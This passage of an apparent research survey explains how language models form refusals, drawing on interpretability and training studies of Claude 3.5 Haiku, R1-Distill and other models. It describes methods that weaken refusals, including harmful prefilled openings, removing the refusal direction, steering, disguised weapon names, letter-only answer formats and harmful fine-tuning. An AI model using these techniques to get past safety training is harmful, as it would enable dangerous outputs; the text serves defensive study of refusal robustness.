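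A refusal doesn't have to open with one particular phrase. Howard and colleagues also sampled replies at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. On harmful prompts that Qwen 2.5 7B normally refuses, 43% of these samples departed from its usual opening within four tokens. The model still refused about 93% of the time on the same benchmark, often with different wording. This suggests that the tendency to refuse exists before the model settles on the wording.

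### When "sorry" becomes the top prediction

Howard and colleagues looked for the layer at which the wording of a refusal appears in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of the model's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". For 17 such refusals, the researchers converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as Kompella and Mahajan did with Sarvam-30B. "Sorry" was the most probable token in none of the 17 at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23.

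Howard and colleagues caution against concluding that the model decides to refuse at this layer. The late layers seem to determine the wording of a refusal that is already likely. By the time the model predicts "sorry", it has already written "I'm". A linear probe on the last token of the prompt could also predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 in all seven models.

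### From specific harms to a refusal in a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024.

The researchers trained a network that approximates the model's MLPs using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced how the active features raise or lower one another's activity and the probability of the next token. The resulting diagram describes the approximation, so they tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model. The method takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another, which matters here. The researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they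 try, and the cases they publish are the successes.

In one case, Claude refuses from the first word. The user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them, which activate "harmful request" features. These activate features for refusing, which raise the probability of "I", the usual first word of Claude's refusals.

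The researchers suppressed parts of this chain and let the model write:

- Without the features for the danger of mixing, it wrote the advertisement, although it eventually added a warning.
- Without the "harmful request" features, it wrote a safety notice about the two chemicals. It still had the information about the danger but did not refuse.
- Without the features that represent a conversation between a human and an assistant, it gave an immediate warning instead of its standard refusal.

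Zhao and colleagues distinguished judging harm from refusing, and the safety notice supports that distinction in a commercial model. The immediate warning suggests that the standard refusal depends on the model's role in a chat and is only one of its possible responses to danger.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that features for specific harms, such as blackmail and assassination, tend to activate the general "harmful request" features across many prompts. The specific features also respond to ordinary text outside any conversation, whereas the "harmful request" features respond mostly when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. Feature dictionaries built only from pre-training text contained very few refusal features. They suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pre-training, and that fine-tuning connects them to a general feature that leads to refusal. Arditi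 and colleagues' measurements on base models are consistent with this.

The position of these features also fits the earlier findings about the assistant header. When a user openly asks for instructions for making a weapon, Claude 3.5 Haiku has one feature related to harm or refusal that is active on the line breaks before the reply, and another that is active on the word "Assistant", which introduces the reply. The model then refuses from the first word.

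### A refusal that came one sentence late

In the same study, the model refused another request partway through its reply. The request was for the same kind of instructions but disguised the name of the weapon, so the model had to work out the word. The model wrote the word, began to give instructions, finished the sentence and then refused. The table shows feature activity from the start of the reply to the end, relative to the openly worded request.

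| Point in the reply | Activity of the features | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | the features on the line breaks and "Assistant" are at about 2% | writes the name of the weapon |
| After the name | two features related to harm or refusal are at about 30% and 10% | begins an instruction |
| After restating the request | features for making the weapon are at about 80% | refuses about 5% of the time |
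| One word later | not reported | declines in about 30% of completions |
| Inside a list of materials | not reported | continues the list more than 99% of the time at each step |
| After the full stop | "harmful request" and "new sentence" features are active | writes "However" (59%), "I" (12%) or "But" (12%) |

At first the model did not refuse, because it had not yet identified the topic. Separate features each raised the probability of some of the word's letters, but nothing combined them into the concept of the weapon. That concept became active only when the model read the word in its own reply.

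Even then, the model did not connect the weapon with the request for instructions. To test this explanation, the researchers strongly activated a feature for making the weapon just after the model had written the weapon's name. The probability of "I" as the next word rose to 85%, and the model refused at once. Activating features for the weapon in general, rather than for making it, raised the chance of a refusal to no more than 6%, even at high strengths.

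By the time the model had restated the request, the features for making the weapon were nearly as active as they were when the request was made openly, so late recognition can't explain the remaining delay. Refusals almost disappeared in the middle of the list, where "I cannot" would be ungrammatical. They were more common just before the list, where the model could still mention some materials vaguely and add that it would not name them. A refusal can therefore begin inside a sentence if the grammar allows it, though a full stop is the clearest opportunity.

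Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay in refusing partly to features that promote grammar and consistency, which push the model to finish a sentence it has begun. This result comes from one prompt on one model, and it was fragile, since changing one word of the disguise made the model very likely to refuse before it gave any instructions.

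### What happened when researchers changed the competing features

After the full stop, one group of features favoured a contrast, as in "However, I cannot". Another group favoured a direct refusal beginning with "I" and lowered the probability of "However". The "new sentence" features, which respond to full stops and similar marks, supported the contrast.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the effect of setting the "new sentence" features to zero in two ways. In one test, they held the attention weights fixed, so the change could not affect which earlier tokens the model attended to. The probability of "However" fell from 59% to 7%, that of "I" rose from 12% to 81%, and the model refused directly. When they let the attention weights change, the most probable next word was "then", at 98%, and the model continued with the instructions.

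The contrast between the two versions suggests that the sentence end matters mainly through attention. With the original attention weights, the model could still refuse without the "new sentence" features. When the weights could change in response, the refusal disappeared. The end of a sentence may therefore lead the model to attend to different parts of the text, such as those that make the request harmful. Or, without these features, the model may process the sentence as unfinished and continue it. The study can't distinguish these explanations because its diagrams don't show how attention weights form.

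Poems provide separate evidence that the model prepares the next stretch of text at a break. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active on the line break before the second line. The researchers tried to replace the planned word by changing features at one token at a time, and the rhyme changed only when they did this at the line break. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. If features at a line break can determine the last word of the next line, features at a sentence break could plausibly determine whether the model continues or refuses in the next sentence.

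Refusals also cluster after sentence ends in models other than Claude. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) reports this pattern in open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

### A refusal that misdescribed a harmless question

If starting a sentence pushes a model to finish it, a model that starts a refusal should tend to finish that too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes such a case, again in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refused a request with the word "bomb" written in an unusual way. It refused at the first word, but the features for making a bomb, which had been central to the earlier refusals, seemed to play no part.

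This suggested that the model might refuse any question about bombs. The researchers then asked how to detect a bomb, keeping the unusual spelling. The model still refused, saying that it does not provide advice about "creating explosives or weapons", which the user had not asked for. When they asked the same question in normal spelling, it gave sensible safety advice.

To find out where the word "creating" came from, the researchers suppressed two groups of features after the model wrote "I do not provide".

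| Features suppressed | How the sentence continued |
|---|---|
| none | a refusal to advise on creating weapons |
| features for the word "bomb" | a refusal to identify or detect particular people |
| features for refusing | "bomb detection" |

With the bomb features suppressed, the model named something else it normally refuses to do. With the refusal features suppressed, it named the user's real topic, although it doesn't normally refuse to discuss that. The model therefore seems to have produced the word "creating" by combining the topic with the need for something that would make sense to refuse. The opening had already committed the sentence to a refusal, and the model filled in a suitable reason.

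The sentence was still a refusal after the researchers suppressed the refusal features, because the words "I do not provide" were already in the text. This suggests that a refusal persists partly because of the words already written. It also makes it more plausible that Gemma called yoga dangerous only because steering had made it start a refusal.

The researchers could not explain why the model refused. When they traced the "harmful request" features back, they mostly reached the part of the computation that their features don't capture. The odd spelling may resemble disguised requests that the model learned in training to refuse, but the researchers found no direct evidence for this. They ask readers to treat the update like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

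### Starting a refusal and sustaining it

A reply that opens with a refusal can still go on to harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a coding model, on harmful examples. They gave it 110 harmful requests and recorded the probability it assigned to a refusal opening. The table shows how many of the replies went on to harmful content.

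| Initial probability of refusing | Requests | Replies that continued harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Even when the model was almost certain to open with a refusal, most replies became harmful. A stronger initial preference for refusing reduced harmful replies only a little. Starting a refusal and sustaining it must therefore depend on partly different things, and training can damage one while leaving much of the other intact.

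This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' results for base models, which nearly always continued a refusal once they had a full opening such as "I apologize, but I cannot". Fine-tuning probably explains the difference. A base model continues a refusal because that is how such sentences usually go. Tian and colleagues' model had been fine-tuned to write harmful answers, which trains every token of the answer. That training may have been strong enough to override the usual continuation.

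Fine-tuning may also damage different things in different models. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. But in Tian and colleagues' model, the preference for a refusal opening stayed above 0.6 for 100 of the 110 requests. These results show that the probability of "I'm sorry" at the first token is an unreliable measure of safety in a fine-tuned model. They don't show how often an ordinary chat model abandons a refusal it has started.

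### Answer formats with no room for a refusal

Pressure against refusing can also come from the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this with a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They gave each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B in two forms, once as an open question and once with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

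The models refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. When the questions they usually refused in open form were made multiple-choice, the models answered them about as accurately as the rest. A high score on a multiple-choice test therefore shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether it would refuse to share it.

The instruction to give only a letter caused most of the effect. Llama usually began its refusals with "I". On questions it usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options without this instruction, and about 0.05 when the instruction was added. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question had much less effect.

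A low probability of "I" is weak evidence by itself, since an instruction to write one letter should make every other word less likely. So the researchers also looked at earlier layers. With open questions, the probability of a refusal word in Llama rose gradually from about layer 11 of 32. With multiple-choice questions, that probability stayed near zero in every layer, while the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18.

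The refusal signal was also weaker in the multiple-choice format. At layer 11, the activations for open questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. So the format seems to keep the refusal signal from forming, as well as making refusal words less likely at the output. The similarity was also lower in Qwen, but the difference was too small and noisy to be strong evidence.

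Epifantsev and colleagues then tested whether choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. In Llama, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This is evidence of competition, but competition explains only a small part of why the letter instruction suppresses refusal, since the refusal word's probability was 0.5 without that instruction. In Qwen, disabling the corresponding heads did not restore refusals.

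### A signal, a pull to continue and a break

The experiments suggest that a refusal becomes likely when activations carry a strong signal that favours refusing and the existing text only weakly constrains the next word. The signal can come from the request or from text the model has already written. The existing text constrains the next word because most possible words would break the grammar or abandon what the reply is doing.

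Figures from Claude 3.5 Haiku show roughly how much the pull can change. Inside the list of materials, the chance of a refusal was below 1%, or odds of about 1 to 99. After the full stop, the words "However", "I" and "But" had a combined probability of 83%, or odds of nearly 5 to 1. If all three words start refusals, the odds rose by a factor of almost 500 within a few words. The features for making the weapon had already reached about 80% of their usual level before the list began, so a stronger signal is unlikely to explain most of that rise. However, the researchers did not measure the pull separately.

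The pull is normally weakest right after the assistant header, when the reply contains no words yet, although a letter-only format creates a strong pull even then. Nearly all refusals in training examples also start right after the header, so refusal is more likely there for two reasons that are hard to separate. Once a reply is under way, it can change course without breaking the grammar mainly at the ends of sentences.

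The end of a sentence is often not enough to trigger a refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused within 50 tokens of continuing a long harmful reply, though 50 tokens of ordinary prose usually contain at least one full stop. Models often did refuse after an inserted header, so a full stop seems to weaken the tendency to continue much less than a new header does, at least in a model of that size. Claude may have refused after a single sentence because it was trained differently, or because it had written only one sentence of instructions.

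The position of the apology in the burglar story fits this account, since the apology opens a paragraph and does not interrupt a sentence. But the model had already continued past many sentence ends and three other paragraph breaks in the four paragraphs before it. Grammar can explain why the refusal came between two sentences, but not why it came in the fifth paragraph instead of the second.

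## Refusal signals during written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens. It sits between an opening and a closing marker, so a full exchange consists of the request, the assistant header, the reasoning, the closing marker and the answer. A model asked for the burglar story might first write a page about what the user probably wants, how much detail of the break-in is acceptable and how the plot should go. Because this reasoning comes between the request and any refusal, researchers can follow a refusal as it forms or fails to form.

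Many of the experiments use R1-Distill models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from its large reasoning model, R1. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models, which answer many harmful requests.

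### A score that drops just before the answer

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to track refusal through the reasoning. They used 256 examples, made up of refused harmful requests from AdvBench and answered harmless requests from a public collection of chats. Each text ran from the request to the closing marker, and the probe's only input was the last layer's activation at the final token. It classified more than 95% of new examples correctly.

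The researchers then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They call its estimated probability of refusal the refusal score. In models that often gave harmful answers, the score on harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off, and dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which belong to a closing template that is the same for every request. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in safer models of the same family. The safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end.

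When the researchers cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. So at least some of the reasoning made an answer more likely. The distilled models may also have learned from their training samples to start an answer after the closing marker, whatever the reasoning contains.

### What the score means in the middle of the reasoning

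Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau in the score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the score could reflect either harm or refusal, because all the refused examples in their training data were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues has the same ambiguity. When the model is about to answer a harmful request, the score drops at the closing tokens, so there it follows the response. In the middle of the reasoning, the score stays high for the same requests, as the harmfulness signal of Zhao and colleagues would.

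*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) gives some support for this. The study translated a model's activations into text at each token as it handled 20 harmful medical requests. Concern about safety appeared both for the 14 requests the model refused and for the 6 it answered. Once the model was writing, refusal language appeared in all 14 refused cases and none of the others.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured the separation between eventual refusals and eventual answers at each point in the reasoning of four open models. They divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the spread within the groups. Separation was high at the first token of the reasoning, low through the middle and high again at the end. The two groups were therefore least separated where Yin and colleagues found a high, steady score.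 Varied wording may explain some of the dip, as it may at ordinary reply tokens.

The refusal direction also changes with token position. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning tokens, and the cosine similarity between the two was generally low.

A probe trained on complete reasoning still works to some extent on unfinished reasoning. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmful requests it answered, so a probe could not succeed just by telling harmful topics from harmless ones. When they applied a probe trained on complete reasoning to unfinished reasoning, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe, rose steadily from about 50 with none of the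 reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. It also did better on unfinished reasoning than probes trained for that purpose. The information it used at the end was evidently present earlier in a weaker form.

### Attention heads that lower the score

Yin and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model that cause the drop. At the closing tokens, they took the output of one attention head at a time and calculated what that head alone adds to the residual stream. Write Δ for this addition, w for the probe's weights and b for its constant. The head's contribution is

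s = w · Δ + b

An attention head lowers the score when w · Δ is negative. The constant is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Most heads had little effect, but a few, mainly in the deeper layers, lowered the score strongly. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

The calculation captures only a head's direct effect on the score, not its effect through later layers. The researchers therefore also switched heads off by setting their output to zero. With all heads active, the two smaller R1-Distill models gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests in JailbreakBench. Switching off about 3% of the heads (roughly 31 of the 1,024 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B) reduced harmful answers to below 10%. Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score at the last token.

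This is good evidence that the heads matter, but weaker evidence that they act at the closing tokens. The formula for switching off a head applies at every position, so the change could also have altered the reasoning. The researchers limited the writing tests to 3% because removing many heads can make a model's output collapse, and a garbled reply would count as harmless. They don't describe testing the effect of switching off the same number of random heads.

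### Repairing the models with 700 examples

The researchers also used the drop to choose training data. For each example, they subtracted the score at the end of the reasoning from its earlier plateau. An example whose score levels off at 0.9 and ends at 0.2 has a drop of 0.7. They fine-tuned two R1-Distill models on the examples with the largest drops and compared the results with those from other ways of selecting from the same data. The table gives the share of harmful answers on two test sets.

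| Training examples | Number | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| all | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| chosen by a safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| largest drop in score | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

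The paper's abstract gives the share of data used as 1.7%, but its introduction gives 1.3%. The abstract is about right, since 700 out of 40,000 examples is 1.75%. The introduction also says that harmful answers fell below 5%, but the table shows 3% to 6%.

Selecting examples by the drop worked nearly as well as the other methods, with far fewer examples. The comparison has no set of 700 random examples, so it's less clear that selecting by the drop made the difference. Other small data sets also work. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies cut the 8-billion-parameter model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 0.3%. The training also raised the model's over-refusal score from 5.2% to 25.2%, a side effect that Yin and colleagues did not measure.

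### Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, without a probe, whether a model has decided before it starts to reason. If it has, different chains of thought for the same request should lead to the same outcome. They generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, and five answers after each chain. Another model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table compares the typical spread (standard deviation) of scores for a request with the spread among answers that follow the same chain of thought.

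| Model | Request alone | Request and reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages probably overstate the effect of the reasoning. If a model complies in only one of its 25 answers to a request, the spread over all 25 is about 0.2. Any way of sorting those answers into groups of five leaves four groups with no spread, so the average spread falls below 0.1 even if the reasoning made no difference.

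Individual requests give much better evidence. For one request about identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B always complied after two of its five chains of thought and always refused after the other three. Chance alone would almost never produce such a consistent split.

To find where the outcomes diverge, the researchers took 32 requests of this kind for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a chain of thought, let the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times, and scored the results. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on. The outcomes often stopped varying after a single sentence in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but settled gradually over the whole chain in GPT-OSS-20B.

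OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about written safety policies, while the distilled model learned by copying R1's text. That could explain the contrast, since a model can copy the form of careful reasoning without learning to act on it. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

Very similar opening sentences can lead to opposite outcomes. The researchers list 28 opening sentences for six harmful requests, with the average score of 15 completions for each sentence. The scores tend to vary with how the sentence presents the request.

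| What the opening sentence does | Sentences | Average score, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Average score, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| says that someone "is asking" for this | 9 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| talks of helping someone or handling a query | 5 | 0.00 to 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| takes up the task as the model's own | 14 | 0.18 to 0.99 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The model nearly always refuses when the opening of its reasoning mentions a person asking, but usually complies when the opening treats the request as the writer's own problem. The opening sentences all came from the Llama model, yet they had similar effects on the Qwen model, which suggests that both learned the pattern from R1.

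One possible explanation is that an opening that mentions someone asking makes the text read as a conversation between a user and an assistant, where refusals are normal. An opening without that person reads like private notes, and people rarely refuse their own requests. The standard refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku also depended on features for a conversation with an assistant. But the wide range in the last row shows that other details of the sentence matter too, and the list includes only selected examples.

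Later sentences in the reasoning may also favour complying. *Self-Jailbreaking* found that, after training on harmless maths or programming problems, reasoning models justified answering harmful requests by making charitable assumptions about the user.

### A habitual first word

Yang, Yu and colleagues looked even earlier, at the first token of the reasoning. They compared three R1-Distill models with ordinary chat models from the same families. To find refusal directions, they switched off attention heads that matter for refusal in the chat models and recorded how the activations changed. They then averaged the refusal signal over all layers at each token.

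At the end of a harmful request, the reasoning models still had much of the chat models' refusal signal. At the first token each model wrote, the reasoning models' signal dropped sharply while the chat models' stayed high. The gap between the two kinds of model, measured relative to the average size of the signals, widened by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter pair and 100% for the 14-billion pair, but only 20% for the 7-billion pair.

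The reasoning models nearly always began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, these two words had almost all the probability (0.55 and 0.45). The researchers also traced which words of the request favoured "Okay" over "Sorry". The most influential instruction word, such as "write", counted more than three times as much as the most influential harmful word in reasoning models, and about twice as much in chat models. Training seems to have given the reasoning models a habit of starting on the task at the point where "I'm sorry" would usually appear.

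The drop in the signal is harder to interpret than the change of wording. The researchers measured the signal at the first written token, which is typically "I" in a chat model's refusal and "Okay" in a reasoning model. Different words produce different activations. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model also showed a drop on harmless requests, where it had nothing to refuse.

Forcing the reasoning to start with the word "Safety" reduced the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better. Adding the refusal directions at only the first token, without any safety text, reduced the rates to 15.0% and 7.4%. A small change at the start of the reasoning can therefore have a large effect on the answer. This doesn't prove that the missing refusal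 signal caused the harmful answers, because adding a signal can reduce them even if its absence wasn't the cause.

The activation at the first reasoning token contains information about the outcome, even when that token is the habitual "Okay". Ri and colleagues trained probes on this activation, and the probes predicted whether the model would eventually refuse or answer with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier that saw only the word did little better than guessing.

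### Where the decision falls

These studies seem to place the decision at three different points: the closing tokens, the opening sentences and the first word. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because all three studies examined R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they measured different things. Resampling best shows when an outcome is settled, because it counts actual refusals and doesn't depend on what a probe has learned.

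On that evidence, the first word alone does little to determine whether the model refuses, since "Okay" comes before both refusals and harmful answers. For requests that the model might either refuse or answer, the rest of the first sentence often determines the outcome, which is fixed long before the closing tokens. The drop that Yin and colleagues found at those tokens may therefore show where their probe starts to track the response, rather than where the model abandons a refusal.

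Ri and colleagues found that whether a model would refuse was settled early across a much wider set of requests. They cut chains of thought at several points and sampled eight answers from each point. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure 4q(1 − q) is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After 20% of the reasoning, it was below 0.2 in every model, including GPT-OSS. This is compatible with the gradual pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS, because they had picked out requests with mixed outcomes. Most requests in the wider set probably had only one likely outcome to begin with.

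The written reasoning often suggests more deliberation than takes place. Ri and colleagues looked for points where the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. About 74% of these switches came when nearly all sampled answers already had the same outcome. Letting a model reason changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of requests, and it did not reduce both harmful answers and over-refusal in any model.

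Whether a model refuses can depend on its written reasoning, even if that outcome rarely changes by itself. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the text from that of the activations in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, steered it away from refusal, and varied what happened to the reasoning.

| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
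|---|---|---|
| original | no | 0% |
| original | yes | 39% |
| removed | yes | 70% |
| rewritten under steering | yes | 94% |
| rewritten under steering | no | 48% |

The last row is the most informative because the model answered nearly half the requests after the researchers had stopped steering and only the rewritten reasoning remained. The rewritten reasoning therefore preserved part of the steering's effect. In the second row, the original reasoning preserved most refusals despite steering. The 70% is harder to interpret without a test that removes the reasoning and leaves the activations unchanged.

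Removing the reasoning made refusals less common in Yang, Meier and colleagues' study, whereas cutting it short made them more common in Yin and colleagues' study, probably because the two used different requests. Yang, Meier and colleagues used only requests that the model refuses, so its reasoning mostly supported refusing. Yin and colleagues included many requests that the models answer, for which the reasoning would more often have led towards an answer. Steering still reversed 39% of refusals when the completed reasoning was left unchanged, so the last step before the answer has some influence of its own.

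## Training and decoding methods that change when a refusal comes

If refusals start at the first word mainly because of training, different training should change when they start. Researchers have tried changing the training examples, altering the model's internal signals, and interrupting the model while it writes. They mostly wanted to prevent harmful answers, so several changed the timing of refusals without measuring it.

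### Why the end of a refusal teaches little

Ordinary safety training uses examples that contain whole refusals, but it mainly changes the first few tokens of the model's response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because a base model already continues a refusal once it has the opening words, so it has little to learn from the later ones.

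The fine-tuning loss pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 at the start of a reply, and gives "that" a probability of 0.95 at the end of "I can't help with that". The push is 0.99 on "Sorry" and 0.05 on "that", so it is about 20 times as strong on "Sorry".

Lyu and colleagues prove that if the later tokens all have probabilities close to 1, a limited amount of training leaves the model's later predictions almost unchanged. Real models only partly meet this condition. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, training still pushes on the token with half its maximum strength, though some of that push only teaches the model to prefer one wording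 of a refusal over another.

Even a strong training signal on the later tokens of an ordinary refusal would not teach a model to stop partway through a harmful reply, because those tokens always follow refusal text.

### Replies that start harmfully and recover

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and every later token a probability of 1. The whole answer would then have a probability of 0, and the model would look safe. But if anything supplied the first token, the model would produce the rest.

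Training on safety recovery examples makes refusals possible later in a reply. Each example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal tokens, so the model learns to refuse after harmful text without learning to write that text.

In half of the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used 256 such examples to fine-tune the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which already had safety training. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, they also included everyday instructions with its own earlier answers. The recovery examples had a weight of 0.2 in the loss and the everyday ones 0.8.

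Retraining Llama cut the share of harmful outputs from 42.1% to 2.8% when a reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with 40. General quality fell slightly. Judges preferred the original Llama to an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained Llama 49.5% of the time.

The examples read oddly. In the sample Qi and colleagues print, the refusal starts right after an instruction, with no full stop between them.

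### How far the recovery reaches

Those tests stopped at 40 tokens, well within the range of the training examples. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training on the same model with harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens, then tested it on longer ones. The share of harmful outputs grew from 3.8% after 25 tokens to 9.0% after 50, 13.2% after 75 and 20.9% after 100. A model trained only on ordinary refusal examples produced harmful outputs 75% to 84% of the time.

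Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used harmful openings of 500 tokens, five times the longest in the original recipe. A recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B refused 47% to 61% of the time across four test sets, while the unmodified model refused 0% to 1.3% of the time. So the benefit shrinks as the opening gets longer, but a good part of it remains at 500 tokens.

Lyu and colleagues tried to make recovery less dependent on position. Their training examples start with a refusal, interrupt it with a short harmful passage, and then return to refusing. For each example, they try 32 places for the interruption and keep the one where continuing the harmful passage is most likely relative to restarting the refusal. In tests with the same kind of interruption, between 2.7% and 5.9% of outputs were harmful, compared with 18% to 34% for the simpler recovery training. But the new method did no better with harmful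 openings, where 21.2% of outputs were harmful after 100 tokens. Models seem to learn to recover from the kind of text used in their training, and none of these data sets contains a reply that starts harmlessly and gradually becomes harmful, as a burglary story might.

Brief fine-tuning can also undo recovery training. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on everyday instructions for 50 steps, its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. They attribute this to a conflict between everyday examples, which train the model to continue smoothly, and recovery examples, which train it to break off. They also warn that recovery training makes models refuse more harmless requests. Their figures show this for Llama 2 but not for Gemma. The recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8% of the harmless prompts with alarming words in XSTest, compared with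 14.0% for the original.

Qi and colleagues also tested the opposite strategy, which leaves refusals at the first word and protects them from later fine-tuning. They multiply the training push at each token by

w = 2 / (1 + (p/q)^β)

where p is the token's current probability, q is its probability in the original chat model, and β sets how strict the protection is. They used β = 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after that, with 0.5 for the first. Suppose fine-tuning has already made a token ten times as probable as it was. With β = 2, w is 2/101, so only 2% of the push remains. With β = 0.1, 89% remains. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests without this protection and 4.6% with it. This makes early refusals last longer, but it does nothing to create late ones.

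### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Recovery examples include harmful text but leave the model's refusal signal intact. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, a method that also interferes with the signal. It finds the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did, then trains the model to refuse while removing that direction at random layers and tokens. Each layer has a 50% chance of selection, and each token within a selected layer has a 50% chance, so on average the model loses the signal at a quarter of all layer and token combinations. The model can reduce its loss only by learning to refuse with what remains. Some of the training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

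The table shows the share of harmful answers from Llama 3 8B in two tests. One starts the reply with harmful text. The other removes the refusal direction, which is recalculated for each trained model.

| Training | Harmful opening | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| original chat model | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| harmful openings only | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| random removal only | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

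Training a model to refuse without its usual refusal direction doesn't by itself enable it to refuse later in a reply. The model still continues a harmful reply that has already begun unless its training included such replies.

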